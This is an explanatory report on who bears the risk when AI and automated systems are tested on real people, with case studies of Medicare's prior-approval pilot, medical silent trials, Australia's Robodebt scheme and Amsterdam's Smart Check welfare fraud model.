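# Who bears the risk when AI systems are tested on real people before they are proven safe

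## How AI systems are tested on real people, and who can be harmed

Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, is running a pilot in six states. Private companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to review requests for 13 kinds of treatment before Medicare will pay for them. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in rural Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection for back pain. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that the pilot required approval in advance. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later, and the two trips took ten hours of driving in total, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

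A pilot is a limited first use of a system on real cases, with real consequences, meant to show whether to use it more widely, though legal definitions vary. Governments and companies have run AI pilots and similar tests on people claiming welfare, residents of policed neighbourhoods, patients, drivers and users of chatbots. Most of these systems find patterns in large amounts of past data and apply them to new cases, and their makers cannot predict how they will behave in every case. Some faults appear only in use, so some people have to encounter the system before anyone knows how safe it is. The operator is the agency or company that decides to use the system on people. The exposed people, meaning anyone the system's errors can harm, may have had no say in that decision.

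### From past data to full use

A cautious operator goes through five stages, and each answers something that the stage before it had to leave open.

| Stage | What the operator does | Who can come to harm | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Runs the system on old records whose outcomes it already knows | Nobody directly | Whether new cases resemble the old ones |
| Shadow test | Runs it on live cases but hides the output from everyone who makes decisions | Nobody, while the output stays hidden | How staff will respond, and whether anyone ends up better off |
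| Pilot | Lets the output affect a limited number of people | Those people, and others around them | Rare harms, slow harms, results in other places |
| Staged rollout | Extends the system to more people or places step by step, with a chance to stop between steps | Each new group in turn | Very rare harms and long-term effects |
| Full use | Applies it everywhere it planned to | Everyone within reach | Whatever nobody monitors |

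Much of the thinking about this sequence comes from medicine, where a shadow test is usually called a silent trial. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) present software for running such trials, which three institutions have used on a model that predicts a genetic mutation from microscope images of tissue. The researchers freeze the model, feed it new cases as they arrive and keep its predictions from the doctors. This can expose faults that tests on old records can miss. For example, information in the finished record may not yet exist when the model needs it, or the prediction may arrive too late to act on. Campanella and colleagues add that their software does not establish that a model is safe or helps patients. Establishing that ultimately takes a study in which the model's output affects care.

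*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical accuracy, but far fewer compared the AI's output with what was actually wrong with the patients, and the review found relatively little on how people would work with the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. The researchers would like hospitals to be required to run one before adopting a tool.

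Good results at one stage are not enough to justify starting the next. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends written acceptance criteria before each step, named people responsible for it, and a way to go back. For features built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a shadow test for high-risk uses and, where the output directly influences what users do, a limited rollout with a stopping rule. This rule sets a threshold beforehand at which the test must halt. Without it, the operator decides whether to halt only after it has spent the money and announced the launch. Makers of consumer software often use a shorter process, the beta test, in which they release an unfinished product and learn its faults from users' experience.

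### Why good results on past data can mislead

A model that scores well on old records can fail on new patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The researchers measured it by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. The kidney model scored 0.90 on past data. In a shadow test on new patients between August and December 2020, it scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed.

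The new patients were younger than the old ones, so the team gave the model each child's age, along with the side of the body the kidney was on. That barely helped, with a score of 0.51. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs too, the score rose to about 0.85. The doctors had never seen the predictions, so the failure harmed no children.

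Epic, a large US maker of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In one of those studies, at the University of Michigan, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 88 of every 100 alarms were false. Patel and colleagues warn that scores can shift considerably when a hospital's patients differ from those used to train the model. Epic's second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of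 an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, though results still vary between hospitals and false alarms remain common. The same study notes that health systems commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

A shadow test can catch a changed file format or an unfamiliar population, but not how staff respond to the AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the other forty were wrong, and on those the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and nearly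 a third of the last forty were wrong, so the size of the drop may differ in a real clinic.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and others dismissed alerts. Sometimes staff neither simply follow a system nor ignore it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, workers with access to an algorithm's risk scores did not investigate more of the highest-scoring children than workers without it. But the children they did investigate were more vulnerable, which could not have been predicted from the accuracy of the scores alone.

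An AI system in use can change the data people use to judge it. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which pushes the applicant into default, so the prediction comes true because the bank acted on it. Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If a hospital model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may follow up and keep the patient well, and the prediction then looks like a mistake.

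When police use their own crime records to decide where to patrol, a feedback loop can lead them to patrol only one area. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled an officer who visits one of two areas each day and records only the crime found there. The chance of visiting each area is proportional to its recorded crime. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area collects records slightly faster and draws more visits, which makes its records grow faster still. In the long run the officer goes only to the second area, although the true rates differ by a single percentage point. Including crimes reported by residents reduces this effect but does not remove it.

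A harmful model can even look more accurate after its launch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare end-stage patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

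As a hypothetical example, suppose that half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with radiotherapy. Of the other half, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without. If the centre treats everyone, half of all patients survive and the model's AUROC is 0.60. If it treats only the slow group, survival drops to 40% but the AUROC rises to 0.71. Anyone monitoring accuracy alone would report a success. To detect the harm, the centre would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, which requires letting the model affect some patients' care.

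### How many harmless cases count as proof

If *n* people are exposed to an AI system in a pilot and none is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that all *n* people escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

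After 100 harmless cases, the rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 100, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless exposures, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Researchers can choose another level of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small pilots. At 99%, the limit after 100 harmless cases rises to about 4.6 in 100. "Proven safe" always means that the rate of harm has been shown to be below some limit, at some level of confidence, and showing this requires exposing people to the risk. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test on 3,000 people will harm three of them on average.

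The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, but it gives much weaker assurance about them. In a pilot with 3,000 people, 150 of whom belong to a minority, finding no harm rules out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000 for the whole group, but only a rate above 1 in 50 for the minority.

A record with no observed harms is also only as reliable as the search for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. An operator that notices only half of the harms has to double the upper bound on the harm rate, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. A false accusation of fraud may take months to surface, after a short pilot has ended. Once a system is updated, earlier harmless cases are weaker evidence of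 its safety because they come from a different version.

### Users, decision subjects and bystanders

Both *n* and the size of the harm depend on whom the operator counts. Users are people who operate or consult a system, such as drivers who switch on driver assistance, people who ask a chatbot for advice, or doctors who read a risk score. Decision subjects are the people the system's output is about. From April to July 2023, for instance, the Municipality of Amsterdam used an algorithm to label applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the result. The applicants were decision subjects, and only officials used the tool. Bystanders are people who neither use the system nor are the subject of its decisions, such as a cyclist in the path of a car that is steering itself.

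Users see the product and can often switch it off, although employers may require employees to use it. People subject to the system's decisions may not know it exists, and the operator usually controls something they need, such as money or medical care. Nobody can ask bystanders for consent beforehand. A carmaker that counted only injured drivers would leave injured cyclists out of its safety record.

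### Five questions for every test

The same five questions apply to a welfare algorithm and to a self-steering car, and the answers make such different tests comparable.

- Who was exposed? The answer has to include everyone the errors could reach, and whether those people were poorer or more marginal than the rest of the population.
- Who could refuse? Under opt-in, people take part only after agreeing; under opt-out, they take part unless they refuse. Either is worth little to someone who has never heard of the test or who would lose a benefit by declining. Research ethics treats consent as a basic principle. Curry's own way out is a longer drive: he told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future treatment.
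- Who gained? Operators may save money, suppliers may earn fees and gather data, and the public may get a better service. In the Medicare pilot the reviewing companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim, reports Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.
- Who could stop it? Often only the operator can, and it may be the party with most to lose from stopping. Courts, regulators and elected councils sometimes have the power too, but they need to know that something has gone wrong.
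- Who paid for errors? People pay in money, but also in time, health and worry, and the person who pays first may never get anything back. Under the Medicare pilot's rules, a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. A patient who gives up and does not appeal costs it nothing.

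## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used averaged tax records to assert unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved a second round of compensation. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot. In July 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that its method did not produce accurate results or comply with social security law.

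Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. Its central rule divided a year's pay by the number of fortnights, so anyone with a calculator could reproduce its mistakes. It is relevant to AI testing because officials expanded an automated system from a pilot to mass use on people who could not refuse it. They had to decide what to measure and when to stop, as Amsterdam and Britain did when they later tried machine learning on claimants. Officials could have measured Robodebt's main fault without exposing anyone to it.

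### How averaging creates a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually holds only an annual total from each employer. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its Centrelink programme, spread that total evenly over the period of employment and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to explain the difference. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

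This example uses invented figures and a simplified income test. A benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before their benefit is reduced, and each further dollar cuts it by 50 cents. A casual hotel worker stays on her employer's payroll all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights of the high season and claims no benefit. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this correctly and receives the full A$500. Her annual pay is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

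| In each fortnight on benefit (invented figures) | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 once DHS adds its 10% recovery fee. Averaging is accurate for someone with steady pay. It can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same test, a person who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should receive A$500 and then A$450, but averaging their income to A$100 a fortnight would make them seem entitled to A$500 both times.

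DHS knew that averaging income could give a wrong result. Its internal guidelines listed part-year work and variable pay among the cases where this could happen, and allowed staff to average only after they had tried every possible means of finding the actual income. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, asked DHS whether it had modelled how many debts would come out too high or too low. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reported that it had not.

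DHS could have tested income averaging on past cases before it sent anyone a letter. For years, its staff had collected payslips and employers' payroll records to review about 20,000 cases annually. They could have calculated an averaged debt for the person in each case and compared it with the debt based on real fortnightly pay, which could have produced an error rate.

### The case for the scheme, and the warning left out of it

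The government had a legitimate aim. Data matching found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, some of them real overpayments, and DHS had the resources to investigate only the riskiest 20,000. In early 2015 it proposed an online system that would let it review every discrepancy since the 2010–11 financial year. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had said in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government included the measure in its May 2015 budget as part of a package to prevent fraud and recover debts, which it expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

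Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 DHS told Morrison that Social Services thought the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft submission to Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

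The Royal Commission, in passages that Beach quotes, found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading social services officials while they prepared the submission. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

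In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in DHS's compliance branch, also expressed reservations about the lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

### From 2,600 people to 783,000 planned reviews

DHS expanded the scheme in four steps, and Glenn gives the numbers for each.

| Start | Stage | Cases | Who worked out the debt |
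|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Manual reviews | About 20,000 a year | Staff, mainly from payslips and payroll records |
| 2015 | Two-phase pilot | 1,000 people, then 1,600 | Staff, from tax data spread over the period |
| July 2015 | Interim process | 100,000 | Staff, who averaged if the person did not give full details |
| July 2016 | Limited online release | About 1,000 | Software, with staff for some exceptions |
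| September 2016 | Full online system | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | Software, with staff for some exceptions |

In the pilot, 69.6% of reviews ended in a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546. Only 40% of people contacted DHS after the first letter, and half of those chose to use the tax office's figures. About 2% appealed, below the usual rate. DHS could see these results as a success, since the method raised money and few people objected.

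None of these figures measured whether the debts were correct. False debts counted towards the 69.6% in the same way as real ones, and people who never responded could not appear among the appeals. Reviewers had decided eight of the 45 appeals and changed the debt in seven. Most of the changes corrected slight miscalculations, but the results should have prompted a closer look. Eight cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but DHS could have checked a random sample of the other debts against payslips.

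The pilot also came too late to inform the main decision. The Royal Commission dates its start to April 2015, after the Cabinet committee had approved the scheme, although Glenn wrote that DHS ran it before seeking government approval. DHS completed its final report on the pilot on 25 August 2015, eight weeks after it had begun applying the new approach to 100,000 cases. By then the government had counted the savings in its budget.

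Results from the interim process were a poor guide to the online system. Everyone who responded during that year spoke to a compliance officer, who could hear an explanation and enter the right data. Most people using the online system had no such conversation. The interim cases also carried a higher risk of overpayment, so the remaining files probably contained a larger share of people who owed nothing. Glenn concluded that the project's managers had missed the significance of both differences.

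The limited online release could have exposed these problems, but it lasted only about two months. DHS had planned to start at full volume on 1 July 2016 but did not do so until September. During 2016 it sent debt notices from the online system to 126,571 people. In February 2017 a redesign team tested a revised version with 26 customers. Glenn described that as more comprehensive user testing than DHS had done before.

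### How the burden of proof moved to recipients

Under the old process, a compliance officer who could not get payslips from a recipient used legal powers to demand payroll records from the employer. DHS stopped doing this under the new scheme, so recipients had to disprove the average themselves, for jobs they had held up to six years earlier. But the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years, and some former employers had closed.

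The first letters gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. They did not explain averaging clearly, and until 20 January 2017 they left out the compliance team's telephone number. Some went to addresses the recipients had left years before. If a person did not respond, the software averaged the tax data, calculated the debt and sent a demand, so nobody could refuse the test by ignoring the letter. At first, the software also added the 10% fee automatically in these cases.

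Cooperating did not always help. A casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed his annual income online because the total was correct. He did not know that the software would average it, and he received a debt of A$3,777. His old employer had closed, so he could not get the payslips Centrelink told him he needed. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his income, the debt fell to zero.

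Another woman, Ms H, had left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. She asked Centrelink to contact the employer, and staff told her that this was her responsibility. A debt collection agency demanded A$5,874 before DHS reduced her debt to zero as well. These real cases involved the same fault as the hotel worker's example, but they came from complaints to the Ombudsman, so they cannot show how common such errors were.

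DHS kept some people out of the fully automated process, including people who lived in remote areas, needed an interpreter or had been flagged in their files for problems such as mental illness or homelessness. But it had designed the flags for people looking for work, so someone who became ill after leaving benefits might not have one. Ms C, a former student with several casual jobs, had no flag. DHS told her she owed A$4,386. She told the minister that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. DHS later recalculated the debt as A$508.

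Some recipients went without food, and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. QLS Proctor, a Queensland legal magazine, reported that Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Why the warnings did not stop it

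By the end of 2016, journalists, community groups and recipients were publicly criticising the scheme. The Ombudsman's office received 1,563 approaches about Centrelink in January 2017, up from 835 the previous July. DHS paused the online system in January and improved its letters and screens, but it continued averaging.

Much of the public argument was about the roughly 20% of people who turned out to owe nothing after DHS contacted them. Critics called this share the error rate. Glenn rejected the term because DHS had only asked these people to explain a discrepancy, and the old manual process had cleared a similar share. He was right about what the figure measured, but it did not show that income averaging was accurate, because it left out everyone who had not managed to correct the average and so still had a false debt on file.

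In April 2017 Glenn recommended clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and a slower expansion. He also accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", and that the system's rules reflected the law. Officials had misled his office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during his investigation. The Royal Commission had found that she did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice when they met, and that her department later supplied the document with a false explanation. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions in its investigation could not be used as evidence in criminal proceedings.

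The online system resumed with the Ombudsman's apparent approval. A tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it for other people. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. DHS had no rule for stopping the scheme if too many debts were wrong, and it could not have applied one because it had not measured the error rate.

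Legal advice and a court case ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In a case Deanna Amato brought over her own debt, the government consented to a court order that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, according to a Senate committee report posted on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022). In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. According to a summary from the financial regulator APRA (2024), the government later reduced to zero all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020.

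### What the government has repaid, and what it still owes

Recipients began a class action in November 2019 and settled it a year later. The government agreed to repay the A$751 million it had unlawfully collected and to add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The interest averages less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. The New Daily (2023) put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which includes cancelled debts. A court approved the settlement in June 2021, and the government distributed the money in 2022.

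The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the first settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled again in September 2025. Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

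Beach approved the second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, on 23 June 2026. It includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Omni Bridgeway, the company that helped finance the challenge, gets A$35 million out of the compensation money.

People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Recipients can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Close relatives can claim for such an illness if a Robodebt materially contributed to a recipient's death. People get nothing if DHS calculated their debts from income details they supplied in response to its letter, even if the letter distressed them.

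Everyone had to register to receive money from the second settlement, which had not been necessary for the first. One objector warned the court that vulnerable people would be unlikely to realise this. About 125,000 people registered, so at least 300,000 of the 433,000 with unlawful debts will receive nothing from the second settlement. Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

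Most of the settlement money had still not been paid in late 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October, gave October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The dispute over Omni Bridgeway's share also continues. The company took it to an appeals court in August, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

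The New Daily puts the total cost to taxpayers at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the government had expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion. People who receive compensation will not pay tax on it or have to report it as income, but those still on benefits must tell Services Australia about the change in their bank balance, which could reduce their payments.

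## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, and Britain's live test

In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over them in 2021. Rotterdam had a model that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city suspended it after Lighthouse found that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in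 2019, and city officials meant to learn from these failures. Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, they measured the system's errors before letting it affect anyone.

### How Smart Check chose whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the city's investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

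The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look, send fewer people to the investigators, and find errors in a larger share of those it sent. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, because an error that officials catch at the start does not become a debt.

The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a contribution from each feature, so staff could see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

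The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of caseworkers, who might have been quicker to suspect some groups than others. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. The data was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

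The city then ran a shadow test, which it called the pre-pilot, on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

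The city had also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few operators do. Their mistakes were the opposite of the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Four measures of fairness

Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on how one counts its errors. Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results broken down by citizenship. Scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group, they are roughly as follows.

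| Out of 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

"Worth investigating" here means that city staff thought an investigation was warranted, not that the applicant had committed fraud. Four common fairness measures use these numbers.

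| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures. The gap was widest in the false positive rate. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that the model was wrong more often when it flagged them.

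No adjustment could have made all of these measures equal. Let *p* be the share of a group that is worth investigating, *d* the false discovery rate, and *t* the share of investigation-worthy cases that the model catches. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *t*

In this data, *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if *d* and *t* had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants because their *p* was higher. *p* came from staff judgements, so if staff were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference in *p* was not real.

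Amsterdam therefore had to choose, and it chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should face the same number of needless investigations per head. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions.

Few operators state so openly how they divide the burden of error, but this rule has limits. Wrongly flagging the same share of each group does not give every honest applicant the same risk. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 150 out of every 1,000 people in each group. With the values of *p* above, an applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and 28% if Dutch.

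The rule also divides the burden only among people who apply for welfare. All of Amsterdam's taxpayers stood to gain from the expected savings, but only applicants could get a visit from an investigator, however evenly the city spread those visits.

### Correcting the model

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Cases worth investigating counted for less if the applicant's nationality was non-Western and for more if it was Western. For cases not worth investigating, the team did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and suspicion, so the model was less likely to rely on features correlated with nationality.

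It worked on the old applications, where the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost the same. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as a reason to continue.

The team had corrected only for nationality, and other gaps stayed or grew. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened the difference. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.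 Testing every such combination soon becomes impractical, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in the group.

After reweighting, the city started the pilot, apparently without a second shadow test on new applicants. The evidence that the correction worked came from old cases. Scoring new applications for a few more months while keeping the scores hidden could have shown whether the correction held up, without putting any applicants at risk.

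### What benefit recipients told the city

Amsterdam consulted many bodies about the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters. The city made changes in response, such as using fewer variables and dropping age, but after two more meetings the members were still against the plan. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

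De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be so, but the argument about proportion does not depend on emotion. The members objected to scoring all applicants to find a few, whatever the error rates, so a fairer model would not have answered their objection.

The city had reasons to try the model. Caseworkers were already screening every application, with biases of their own, and more than half of the investigations found nothing. If Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer innocent people would have faced investigation. The city also listed safeguards in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, written before it had the pilot's results. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision, and staff would be trained not to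 rely too heavily on the model.

The Participation Council could advise but not veto, and the elected city council had little more influence. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### The 2023 pilot

Sources differ on when the pilot ran. Officials planned to start in March 2023, the city's Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the results, gives June to August. The June to August dates are probably right, because the city wrote its register entry before the pilot ended, and the same entry lists September 2023 as the end of the algorithm's use.

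The sources also disagree about whether people reviewed the same applications in parallel. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse, which also worked on that article, writes in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The register makes it possible to reconcile the two accounts. An enforcement employee checked the applications the model flagged, while ordinary benefits staff processed the rest and could still refer one for investigation. So people looked at the applications, but apparently nobody screened them independently of the model.

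This weakened the pilot as a test because the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. It could only compare the model with caseworkers' earlier performance on other applicants.

The city ran every incoming welfare application through the Smart Check model, nearly 1,600 in all, so the only sure way to avoid it was not to apply.

Smart Check flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. It was hardly any better at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

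Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which fits the share of training cases that needed investigating. Suppose a model catches half of the cases that need investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 cases need investigating, it flags 250 people rightly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 do, it flags 35 rightly and 279 wrongly. Smart Check did not do that badly, but it was trained on data like the first group and then used on cases closer to the second. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

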